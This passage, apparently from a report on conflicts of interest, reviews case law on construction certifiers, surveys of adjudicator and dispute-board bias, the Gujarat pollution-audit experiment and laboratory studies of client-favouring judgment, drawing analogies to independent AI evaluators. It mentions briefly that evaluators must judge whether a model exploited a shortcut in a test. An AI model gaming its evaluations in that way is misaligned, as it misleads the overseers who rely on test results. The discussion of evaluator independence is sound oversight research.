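Courts had already applied this duty to people much closer to the employer than Mace. In *Panamena Europea Navigacion v Frederick Leyland and Co* (1947), ship repairers needed a certificate from the shipowner's surveyor, who was also the shipowner's president, before they could be paid. The House of Lords held that the repairers could not complain about this arrangement, since they had agreed to it, but that they were entitled to his independent opinion. He had refused to consider a certificate until he received information that the contract did not entitle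 him to. Because the shipowner had supported his refusal, the repairers could claim payment without a certificate.

So St James Homes could not certify, even though a company president could. Jackson explained that a contractor is normally protected by having a professional who is separate from the employer make the decision, and by that professional's duty to be fair. Scheldebouw would have lost the protection of a separate decision-maker. He thought a senior professional can put an employer's interests aside, but an organisation finds it harder to decide against itself, and property developers "do not always welcome" large awards to contractors, however well deserved. Scheldebouw had also priced its bid on the assumption that somebody else would be the construction manager. On the developer's reading of the contract, it could have dismissed the architect and the cost consultant too and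 done all three jobs, which its own barrister called "the Armageddon scenario".

The judgment left most of the structural conflict in place. Jackson also held that the developer could replace the construction manager with someone other than itself. An employer can still certify its own project if the contract expressly says so. The Court of Appeal accepted such a clause in 1996, in a case about the Docklands Light Railway, though evidently with misgivings. The rule in *Scheldebouw* thus protects a contractor only from a conflict it could not see, and so could not price, when it signed.

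### Who can sue the certifier

In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah*, the owner of a house sued a firm of architects that had certified payments for defective work in 1964. The owner had to pay the builders, who later went into liquidation, so the money could not be recovered. The architects relied on a 1901 decision that treated a certifier who had to be fair as a kind of arbitrator, immune from negligence claims. Reid and colleagues overruled that decision because an arbitrator decides a dispute that two parties have submitted, whereas an architect investigates and values the work, usually before any dispute exists. The architects were therefore liable to their client for damages, which the parties had agreed at £2,000.

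Lord Reid left open whether an architect might owe a similar duty to the contractor. The Court of Appeal considered that question for engineers in *Pacific Associates v Baxter* (1990). A contractor dredging in Dubai had claimed extra payment for unexpectedly hard ground, and the engineer had rejected the claims. The contractor settled with the employer and then sued the engineer for the rest, alleging negligence and a failure to act impartially. The court held that the engineer owed the contractor no duty of care. The contractor could take the employer to arbitration over any decision it disliked, and the contract contained a clause disclaiming the engineer's liability.

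Mondaq's *Contract administrators the obligation of impartiality and liability for incorrect certification* describes how courts elsewhere followed *Pacific Associates*. A Hong Kong court refused to let a contractor add architects as defendants for failing to certify promptly and impartially. In the Australian case *John Holland Construction v Majorca Projects* (2000), the judge also followed *Pacific Associates*, although the employer had gone into liquidation and the architect was the only defendant left. The contractor's remedy against the employer, which was supposed to make a claim against the certifier unnecessary, was by then worth very little.

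This asymmetry can bias a certifier's decisions even if the employer applies no pressure. Suppose the evidence about the late drawings supports anything from 16 to 24 days, each day is worth £10,000, and the Engineer thinks 20 is most likely. If the Engineer allows 20 and the right answer is 16, the employer has lost £40,000 and may have a claim for negligence. If the right answer is 24, the contractor has lost £40,000 and has no claim against the Engineer. An Engineer who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore allow 16, which removes the risk of a claim but doubles the contractor's possible loss to £80,000.

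Lord Reid had suggested that one possible reason for arbitrators' immunity from being sued was that they might otherwise be influenced by the thought that one side was more likely to sue than the other. He didn't think the reasons for immunity applied nearly as strongly to architects. But after *Pacific Associates*, certifiers faced that kind of one-sided risk.

The cases don't show how strong the tilt is. An honest error is not necessarily negligent, and a certifier can usually correct an overpayment in the next certificate. The owner in *Sutcliffe* lost his money largely because the builders became insolvent. A determination that is too low can also cost the employer interest and legal fees, and the employer may blame the Engineer for them.

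The asymmetry isn't inevitable. *In Principle* argues that under article 415 of the Polish Civil Code, a contractor can sue the Engineer directly for harm caused by the Engineer's fault. Under article 474, the contractor can hold the employer responsible for the Engineer's failures, and the employer can then recover the money from the Engineer. If Polish courts accept this, an Engineer there could face a claim for being too harsh on the contractor as well as for being too generous.

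### Can a duty of neutrality bind an employer's agent?

An employer who signs a standard contract agrees to pay the contractor what the contract provides, so an Engineer who works out that sum fairly is doing what the client agreed to. As Lord Morris said in *Sutcliffe*, "He is not employed by the owner to be unfair to the contractor." Lord Reid added that only someone with a very low view of employers and professionals would expect anything else. In *Perini v Commonwealth of Australia* (1969), which Jackson relied on, the court required even a salaried government official to act fairly towards the contractor when certifying.

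Sceptics point to the Engineer's ties to the employer. In *Beaufort Developments v Gilbert-Ash*, Lord Hoffmann remarked that an architect who is the employer's agent "can hardly be called independent", which was one reason he wanted courts to be able to revise architects' certificates. Fenwick Elliott finds it hard to see how an employee of the employer could be neutral. The duty to be independent and impartial is also less strict than it sounds. In a 2005 case, the Court of Appeal held that an engineer making a decision didn't have to follow the rules of natural justice, such as giving both sides a hearing. In the same case, Lord Justice Rix said that "independence" and "impartiality" must mean less for an engineer employed by the employer than they do elsewhere.

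The first side has won in English law, where the duty exists and an employer who undermines it can lose the protection of the certificate. It is less clear that the duty changes many decisions. The contractors who succeeded in *Hickman* and *Panamena* could point to a letter or an unjustified demand, and the contractor at St Pancras had witnesses to a speech. An Engineer who sincerely finds the employer's account more convincing, and allows 16 days, leaves no such evidence. That Engineer may even satisfy Jackson's test, which requires best endeavours to reach the right decision.

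A second decision by someone the employer can't dismiss is likely to do more against sincere bias than any adverb the contract uses to say how the Engineer must decide. That makes the move to dispute boards the most important of FIDIC's changes, provided that contractors use them. Scheldebouw's barrister told the court that contractors accept most of a construction manager's decisions because even a strong challenge takes time and money. Contractors could equally accept them because most are fair, and court judgments can't show which explanation is right. Surveys and project records are better evidence.

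## Surveys and records of engineers, adjudicators and dispute boards

The best test of whether Engineers favour the employer would be to compare several hundred determinations with the figures dispute boards or arbitrators later reached on the same claims. No such comparison appears to exist. Engineers send their determinations only to the parties, boards and arbitrators usually sit in private, and most claims end in unpublished settlements. Researchers have instead collected opinions, counted challenges and used the records of a few public authorities. They know more about adjudicators and dispute boards, whom the employer does not choose alone, than about Engineers.

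### What is known about Engineers

Most of the figures relevant to Engineers are about the causes of disputes. Lumbwe compiles several of these surveys and argues that Engineers cause many of the claims they later decide. HKA, a consultancy that works on construction disputes, ranked 30 causes across 1,400 projects in 94 countries. Failures of contract management or administration came third, and late, incomplete and incorrect designs took the next three places. Arcadis, another consultancy, listed the top three causes each year from 2011 to 2022, and failure to administer the contract properly was on nine of the twelve lists. In a 2019 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm Pinsent Masons, 63% of respondents named poor contract management as a common cause.

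These surveys support the claim that Engineers often judge the consequences of their own work, but they don't show how Engineers judge them. A late drawing causes a claim even if the Engineer then grants all the extra time the contractor asks for. "Bias and/or failure to cooperate" ranked only 25th on HKA's list, but this is weak evidence that Engineers are impartial, because the item covers everyone on the project and bias is much harder to find in the files than a late drawing. Failure to make interim awards of time and compensation, which reached the top three on the Arcadis lists in 2011, 2012 and 2020, is more informative. An Engineer who favoured the employer would hold back such awards, but so would one who was overworked or waiting for better records.

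Practitioners still disagree about the Engineer's neutrality, even though FIDIC's 2017 edition requires the Engineer to act neutrally. *FIDIC Contracts* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), describes the debate at FIDIC's users' conference in December 2025. Contractors there thought it was human nature to lean towards whoever pays, perhaps without noticing. Others replied that an engineer who worked on the design is often best able to resolve a problem with it. At a lunch event run by the German Arbitration Institute (DIS) in June 2025, speakers accepted that the Engineer's independence can look compromised from the outset, because the employer usually hires the Engineer before the contractor and the Engineer often helps to select the contractor. But they thought that fairness in practice mattered more, and that contractors also cause disputes by submitting claims with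 too little evidence. Neither event produced any figures.

California has the closest thing to a record of what happens when someone else reviews the owner's position. Its transport department, Caltrans, uses dispute boards that make non-binding recommendations. *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025) reports the results for 1,182 issues. The boards favoured the contractor on 48%, favoured Caltrans on 37% and split the remaining 15%. Caltrans accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, so it accepted a recommendation in the contractor's favour on about 27% of all issues.

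An issue normally reaches a board because the contractor wants more than the department will give, so nearly every correction has to favour the contractor. This pattern therefore doesn't prove that the department's engineers had been too harsh. An unbiased engineer makes mistakes in both directions, but those that favour the contractor seldom reach a board unless the owner complains. To measure bias, a researcher would need a sample of determinations that includes unchallenged ones, and would have to check whether the errors mostly favoured one side.

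### How often users suspect adjudicators

In the United Kingdom, the parties or a nominating body choose the adjudicator, who depends less on one side than an Engineer does. The adjudicator usually decides at the end who pays the fee. Users of the system told researchers at King's College London that the loser most often pays the whole fee, or that the adjudicator divides it according to how far each side succeeded. The fee typically totals between £12,000 and £14,000.

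Many users have nevertheless suspected an adjudicator of bias. For *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Nazzini and Kalisz (2022) surveyed 257 people, mostly surveyors, claims consultants and lawyers. They recruited respondents through professional networks, alumni lists and nominating bodies, so there is no meaningful response rate. They asked only people who did not mainly work as adjudicators about bias. Of the 200 who answered, 40% had suspected at least once in their careers that an adjudicator favoured one party. Among the 80 who gave reasons, 63% cited the adjudicator's relationship with a party or its representatives, and 28% cited earlier services for a party or other involvement in the case. In the same survey, 45% said adjudicators rarely or never volunteer facts that might look like bias, but 78% said adjudicators put the two sides on an equal footing always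 or most of the time.

*2023 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Kalisz, 2023) reports the following year's survey, which received 158 replies and asked only about the past year. Of 111 people, 27% had suspected bias, and relationships were again the most common reason. 88% wanted adjudicators to make a declaration about conflicts of interest when they accept a case.

These percentages may make suspected bias seem more common than it is, because they count people and not decisions. A solicitor who has taken part in 50 adjudications, with a 1% chance of suspecting bias in each, has about a 40% chance of suspecting it at least once. For someone with six cases in a year, a 5% chance in each would produce roughly the 27% in the second survey. The surveys also didn't ask whether the people who suspected bias had lost. Most adjudications disappoint someone, and a party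 that has just lost may give more weight to the fact that the adjudicator knows the other side's consultant.

Nazzini thinks the suspicions are probably only a matter of perception, because courts have very rarely refused to enforce a decision on the ground of bias. Formal complaints are rare too. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024), the last report of the three-year project, dropped the question about suspected bias but again counted them. Together, the three reports record about 8,400 referrals and 120 complaints over four years. Many of the complaints were about matters such as fees or jurisdiction. The nominating bodies upheld 18 complaints and removed nobody from their panels.

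Court findings are also a poor measure of bias. Nazzini and Godhe found 219 reported judgments by the specialist construction court on enforcement since October 2011. In 20 of them, the losing party successfully relied on a breach of natural justice, which includes bias but also faults such as ignoring a key issue. At most 20 of the judgments therefore involved proven bias. An adjudicator who leans slightly towards a familiar firm, like a sincerely biased Engineer, may leave no evidence for a court to consider. The true rate of bias could be well above what courts have found and still far below what users suspect.

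### Repeat appointments in two English cases

Adjudicators and the firms that appear before them meet often. In 2024 the nominating bodies had 791 panel places and received 2,264 referrals. Many adjudicators sit on several panels, most commonly three in the 2023 survey. If each adjudicator held three places, about 260 people would share the referrals, or eight or nine each a year. A claims consultancy that handles dozens of cases would meet the same adjudicators repeatedly.

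*Cofely v Bingham* (2016) shows how much income such meetings can bring. Cofely, an energy company, had hired the claims consultancy Knowles to help recover extra time and money on a London project. The two disputed Knowles's fee and went to arbitration, and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators appointed Anthony Bingham, a barrister who also worked as an adjudicator. During the arbitration, a judge in a different dispute found a strong initial case that a Knowles representative had misled another nominating body to keep certain adjudicators from being chosen. Bingham had been the adjudicator in that dispute. Cofely's lawyers then asked him about his dealings with Knowles.

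Over the previous three years, 18% of Bingham's appointments and 25% of his income as an arbitrator and adjudicator had come from cases in which Knowles was a party or represented one. Both shares are above the 10% or 15% thresholds in other professions' rules. Nominating bodies, not Knowles, had made the appointments, but a firm can still influence the choice if it can tell a nominating body whom it wants or wants to exclude. When Cofely raised questions, Bingham called a hearing and aggressively pressed its lawyer on whether the questions were justified. Mr Justice Hamblen held that there were grounds to remove him.

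He did so for apparent bias, which exists if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased. Cofely did not have to show that Bingham had decided anything wrongly. The 25% figure measures how much Bingham depended on a firm's cases, and nobody in the litigation measured whether that dependence had changed his decisions.

The UK Supreme Court considered a different kind of repeat appointment in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020). Halliburton had worked on the Deepwater Horizon oil well, which blew out in 2010, and wanted its insurer, Chubb, to cover a settlement. The High Court chose the chair of the three-person tribunal. He later accepted two more appointments arising from the same accident, one of them from Chubb, without telling Halliburton. Halliburton worried that he would earn fees from Chubb's appointment and that Chubb could learn from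 that case how he was thinking about Halliburton's.

The Supreme Court held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose appointments that might reasonably give rise to doubts about their impartiality, and that the chair had breached this duty by not disclosing the one from Chubb. But it refused to remove him because the law on disclosure had been unclear at the time, the other cases were likely to end early on a preliminary point, and he had received no secret financial benefit. The court recognised that arbitrators, unlike judges, may have a financial interest in further appointments. It also accepted that in some fields, such as shipping and commodities, the parties expect the same arbitrators to sit repeatedly and may not need to be told each time.

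*Halliburton* did not overturn *Cofely*. In *Cofely*, the repeated work made up a quarter of the arbitrator's income from such cases, and he resisted questions about it. In *Halliburton*, the concern was one overlapping appointment by a party, and the chair apologised for not mentioning it and offered to consider resigning from the later cases. English law therefore has no fixed number of appointments or share of income that disqualifies a decision-maker. It relies heavily on disclosure, and many of the adjudication users King's surveyed thought they weren't getting it.

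### When both sides pay

In his foreword to the King's survey of dispute boards, the former judge Sir Vivian Ramsey explains that boards developed partly because people came to think the Engineer might no longer be impartial. A board does much the same job, but the parties normally appoint it together and share its cost.

Splitting the bill may help because a board member who favours the employer risks losing work from contractors. An Engineer who allows 12 days instead of 20 pleases the employer, the only client. A board member who does the same also displeases the contractor, and either party can refuse to accept that member on the next project. Joint appointment affects selection too. An employer can propose a candidate it knows is strict, but a contractor that knows this can object.

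The protection is weaker if one side uses dispute boards far more often than the other. A road authority may set up 20 boards over a few years, while a contractor may appear before only one of them. Even if each pays half of every fee, a member who wants more work has more reason to please the authority. In California, boards sided with contractors more often than with Caltrans, so the figures show no obvious sign of this bias, but they don't show how often an impartial board would have sided with contractors. Shared payment can also encourage compromise. A member who wants both parties' approval might allow a contractor 16 extra days when the evidence supports 20. Caltrans's boards split only 15% of issues, though a board can also compromise by deciding half of the issues in each side's favor.

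Nazzini and Macedo Moreira (2024), in *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey*, gathered answers from more than 200 individuals, companies, institutions and funders, who reported 4,019 boards over six years. According to Glover, 83% of the individuals had suspected a board's chair or sole member of bias no more than 10% of the time. This figure can't be directly compared with the 40% for adjudicators because the questions differ. Someone who suspected bias in one case in 20 would be counted in both the favourable 83% here and the unfavourable 40% in the adjudication survey.

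Most respondents to earlier surveys already liked dispute boards. Kathleen Harmon, an American researcher, first surveyed people at the annual meeting of the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation (DRBF), a non-profit that promotes boards, and later surveyed a much larger group. The foundation has also run its own surveys. The table gives the main results as Glover reports them.

| Survey | Replies | Selected result |
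|---|---|---|
| Harmon, at the DRBF meeting | 50 of 63 | 89% said boards keep the cost of disputes down |
| Harmon, second survey, 2002 | 456 of 703 | 73% said boards resolve disputes better than arbitration |
| DRBF, 2010 | 116 of 929 | 51% rated recommendations very good, 34% mixed |
| DRBF, presented in 2018 | 231 projects | Parties took 6% of 512 decisions to arbitration |
| King's College London, 2024 | Over 200 | 83% suspected the chair of bias at most 10% of the time |

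Only one in eight people replied to the 2010 survey, and 72% of those who did were members of the foundation. Glover was the foundation's president when he wrote the article and had served on the steering committee for the King's survey. He acknowledges the risk of selection bias, so he puts more weight on the transport departments' records.

People who know boards less well are less confident in them. In a 2020 study in Indonesia, 45 employers and 80 contractors gave their reasons for being reluctant to use boards. Doubts about the members' impartiality ranked second among the employers' reasons and third among the contractors'. Complaints about the Engineer's neutrality, by contrast, come mainly from contractors. If both sides distrust a board about equally, the method of payment is less likely to favour one of them, though the members may still be biased for other reasons.

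A board can correct the Engineer only if the contract provides for one. Glover cites a study of 454 projects in 74 countries which found that parties deleted or amended the dispute board clause more often than any other clause in the FIDIC contract. In the King's survey, 26% of the companies and other organisations had discussed including a board and decided against it, mostly because of the cost. The DRBF estimates that a board costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the final contract price, which the parties share equally. Without a board, a contractor on an international project may have to begin an arbitration to challenge the Engineer's decision on 12 days of extra time, so the decision will often stand.

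### Why few challenges do not prove that decisions are correct

Supporters of adjudication and dispute boards often point out that few cases go on to court or arbitration. In the 2022 survey by Nazzini and Kalisz, 67% of respondents said that fewer than 5% of adjudicated disputes, or none, did so. In 2024, 52% had seen none do so in the past year. The 2024 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half the respondents had taken part in only one to five adjudications that year. Even if 10% of disputes went further, 73% of people with three cases would see none that did.

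The larger difficulty is that parties may accept a decision they think is wrong because challenging it would cost too much. In the late drawings example, suppose the contractor deserves 20 days, the Engineer allows 16, and each day is worth £10,000. The contractor has lost £40,000. It thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the money back from an adjudicator, so the claim is worth £24,000 on average. Its own lawyers and delay expert will cost £25,000, which it normally can't recover even if it wins. It also has a 40% chance of having to pay the adjudicator's £13,000 fee, which brings the expected cost to £30,200. The contractor therefore accepts 16 days, and an Engineer could take four days off every claim of this size without facing a challenge.

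Fear of losing work can have the same effect. A claims consultant from Northern Ireland told Nazzini and Godhe that firms in the supply chain avoid sending the notices their contracts require because they don't want to damage relationships and lose work. A contractor that won't send a notice is unlikely to challenge a determination that is a few days short.

Adjudication users don't seem to regard unchallenged decisions as correct. In Nazzini and Kalisz's 2022 survey, only 15% of 249 respondents said they had never seen a clear error that affected the outcome. Almost half thought such errors occurred in more than 10% of decisions. These estimates may be too high, because the survey counted perceived errors and losing parties see more errors than winning ones. But the same respondents reported that very few disputes continued after adjudication, so many must have seen clients live with decisions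 they believed to be wrong.

The construction court fully enforced 77% of the decisions in the 219 judgments mentioned above, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The judge normally asks whether the adjudicator had the power to make the decision and followed a fair procedure. A mistake about the facts or the law is not a reason to refuse enforcement. The judgments are also a small and unusual sample. There were about 17 a year, compared with roughly 2,000 referrals a year recently, and most claims in that court settle before judgment.

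The DRBF's figures are better because arbitrators fully reviewed some of its decisions. Its 2018 survey covered 512 decisions, and the parties complied with 66% of them immediately. That leaves about 174, but only 32 went to arbitration, so in most of the others the parties must have complied later, settled, given up or still been arguing. Arbitrators overturned seven of the 32, or 22%. Glover divides the seven by all 512 and treats the result, 1.4%, as powerful evidence that boards are effective. It is good evidence that they end disputes, but it is their error rate only if every decision that wasn't arbitrated was correct. If the other 480 were wrong as often as the 32, they would contain another 105 mistakes. The real number is probably lower, since parties have more reason to challenge bad decisions than good ones, but the survey doesn't show how much lower.

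## Experiments on paid reviewers

Surveys and project records seldom show what a reviewer should have concluded. An experimenter can measure that separately, or give several reviewers the same file and change only who hires them. The most informative of these experiments was on audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Like many AI evaluators, the auditors there were chosen and paid by the companies they reviewed.

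### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring industrial plants likely to pollute heavily to commission an environmental audit every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They were supposed to measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke and report the readings to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

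The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Every audit team had to meet technical standards and renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plants still chose the next auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

Low prices suggest that many auditors weren't taking all the readings. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a complete audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

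### The reform and the sample

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Just before the 2009 audits, they randomly chose half of 633 plants for the new system. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 473 plants, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

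- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. The money came from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study, not from the plants.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing for the work.
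- In the second year only, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Random assignment lowers the incentive condition's p (the chance that an honest report loses the client), and back-checks raise its q (the chance of exposure).

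Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had received no warning, and the results didn't affect anyone's pay. The back-checks gave the researchers an independent measure of pollution under both systems.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, only 7% of the auditors' readings exceeded the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particulate matter (small particles and droplets in boiler smoke), compared with 59% of the readings in the back-checks. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it.

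Only 19% of the back-checks fell in the same range below the limit, which is evidence against two innocent explanations for the cluster. If plants were spending just enough on pollution control to stay legal, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to flatter clients would have reported those low readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a figure just under the legal limit by default because real measurements cost money. Some of the false reports therefore came from skipped measurements rather than altered results.

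The table compares the two systems in the second year. "Wrongly shown as legal" means the share of readings that were legal in the audits minus the share that were legal in the back-checks. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
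| Readings wrongly shown as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average audit reading compared with back-check | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but the auditors' particulate readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did.

The 29% figure may overstate how often auditors lied, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day, while the back-checkers came without warning. But plants under both systems had the same notice of audits, so advance notice can't explain why the gap between audits and back-checks was so much smaller under the new system.

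### The same firms under both systems

The new system could have produced better reports without changing how any firm behaved, if honest audit firms volunteered for it and dishonest ones stayed away. Duflo and colleagues could test this because 9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second worked under both systems at once. A firm with capacity left after its random assignments could sell it to plants under the old system.

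Across all audit firms, auditors were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system. Within the same firm, the difference was 18 points. The same firms reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them, as one would expect from a structural conflict. The within-firm difference is also evidence against the idea that better pay made firms honest simply by making them richer, since they could have spent the extra money on careful work for all their clients.

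Comparing each firm's readings with back-checks gives a less precise estimate, because far fewer readings had a back-check. The improvement within firms on this measure was 0.15 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The trial tested random assignment, the fixed fee and back-checks only as a package, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the trial. With a fixed fee but no random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If the fee didn't cover laboratory tests, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip them.

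There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus had its own effect. But the auditors had just learned how their first-year readings scored against the back-checks, and a new random draw had changed which audit firms worked at which plants. Either could have contributed. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system began to report more accurately at plants under that system, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

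The higher fee probably did little by itself. It gave a firm about 21,000 rupees more than the old average price, but a firm that started doing the work properly would spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel, sampling and laboratory tests. Without the threat of back-checks, a firm would on average have earned more by taking the new fee and continuing to invent readings.

### Cleaner plants and a new policy

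About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although other samples from those plants suggest that their readings were genuine.

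The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from accurate reports. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or had the power disconnected in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

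A post on the policy blog gulzar05 (2015) objects that the old system was a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline". It adds that some Indian states already used randomly assigned audits for small engineering works such as school buildings. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, since a better system would have had less room to improve. But the old system was a real one, with certificates, rotation and penalties that a court had ordered.

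Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), the non-profit that supported the study, the regulator in 2012 approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and put them into effect in January 2015. The approved changes did not include pay for accuracy. The adoption shows that a regulator considered the system workable, but it does not show that the improvement lasted. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

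National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) only partly follow the trial. Rule 13 requires random assignment of auditors, but rule 3 also lets them do audits assigned by a plant's owner. The rules leave the fee to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they don't mention conflicts from how auditors are paid. If owners can choose and pay auditors under rule 3, those audits will have the same structural conflict as Gujarat's old ones.

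The auditors in Gujarat took instrument readings that a second team could repeat. An Engineer who certifies how much concrete a contractor has poured does similar work, and so does an evaluator who runs a standard test on a model. Decisions about how many days of delay a late drawing caused, or whether a model exploited a shortcut, are harder for a second team to check. Laboratory studies have looked more closely at how a client's interests affect judgments of this kind.

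### Leaning towards the client without noticing

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a large US accounting firm five short problems for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. In one problem, a sports shop had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers.

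The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a difference of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. The effect is modest, but it came from a few words in a made-up case, with no real client or fee. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

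The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's were too strict. When the auditors gave their own figures for the accounts, those working for the company again favoured it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and valued a company that the buyer and seller would then bargain over. Each agent first gave the client a report on the price. The agent then gave a private valuation, which only the experimenter would see, and was told to make it as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of the average expert valuation, which was $14 million. The experts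 were eight professors of accounting and finance.

On average, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million and buyers' agents put it at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, three times the effect among the professional auditors. But the agents in this experiment had worked for a real person and had already taken that person's side in a report.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some received $3 plus a payment that rose with their client's success in the bargaining, and some received $3 plus up to $10 at the client's discretion, to imitate the prospect of future business. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even agents on a fixed fee favoured their client, though they gained nothing by it. But there were only 56 agents, spread across six combinations of role and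 payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect and doesn't rule out that fixed fees reduce bias.

In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed fee, but some got to know their clients better than others. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some talked with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents still valued the company $5.2 million higher than buyers' agents did. The valuations of agents who never met their clients favoured those clients by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but this difference may be due to chance.

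Most agents didn't realise how biased they were. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57% of agents bet money that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. Agents who had knowingly biased their valuations would have had little reason to make that bet.

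Another possible explanation is that agents wanted their private figures to match the reports they had already given their clients. Moore and colleagues accept this but think professionals would feel the same pressure even more strongly. The experiments also leave out things that could restrain a professional, such as lawsuits and penalties for fraud.

These agents advised one side and then had to judge impartially, like an Engineer who has spent a year giving instructions on the employer's behalf. An AI evaluator that also advises a developer on its safety practices is in a similar position, while one that only tests models is more like the auditors in the first experiment.

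Paying for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat, but it didn't remove the bias in these experiments. One likely reason is that an auditor who has invented a reading can become more accurate by taking a real one, while someone who sincerely believes that a company is worth $17 million doesn't know what to correct. Moore and colleagues also offered the bonus to every agent, so they couldn't measure whether the bias would have been larger without it.

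### Forensic experts on opposing sides

Expert witnesses often favour whichever side hired them, but this doesn't prove that being hired changed their opinions, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that this selection makes it almost impossible to study the experts' bias in real cases.

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files. They falsely led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk assessment scales, and their scores tended to favour the side they believed they were working for. Because the researchers had assigned the experts to sides,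 the difference couldn't be explained by lawyers choosing experts who already favoured their case.

Of the laboratory designs, this one gives the strongest evidence about technical reviewers. The participants were experienced, did a task from their own profession and believed that the work was real. The bias appeared even though they used established scoring scales. A developer and an evaluator who agree on a scoring guide in advance may reduce the room for judgment, but they shouldn't assume that they have removed it.

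In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie said the effect was surprisingly easy to find, although most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* discusses a later study, which suggests that the quality of the evidence also matters. If so, payment should affect a reviewer's opinion of a delay claim more when the site records are poor than when the site diary is complete.

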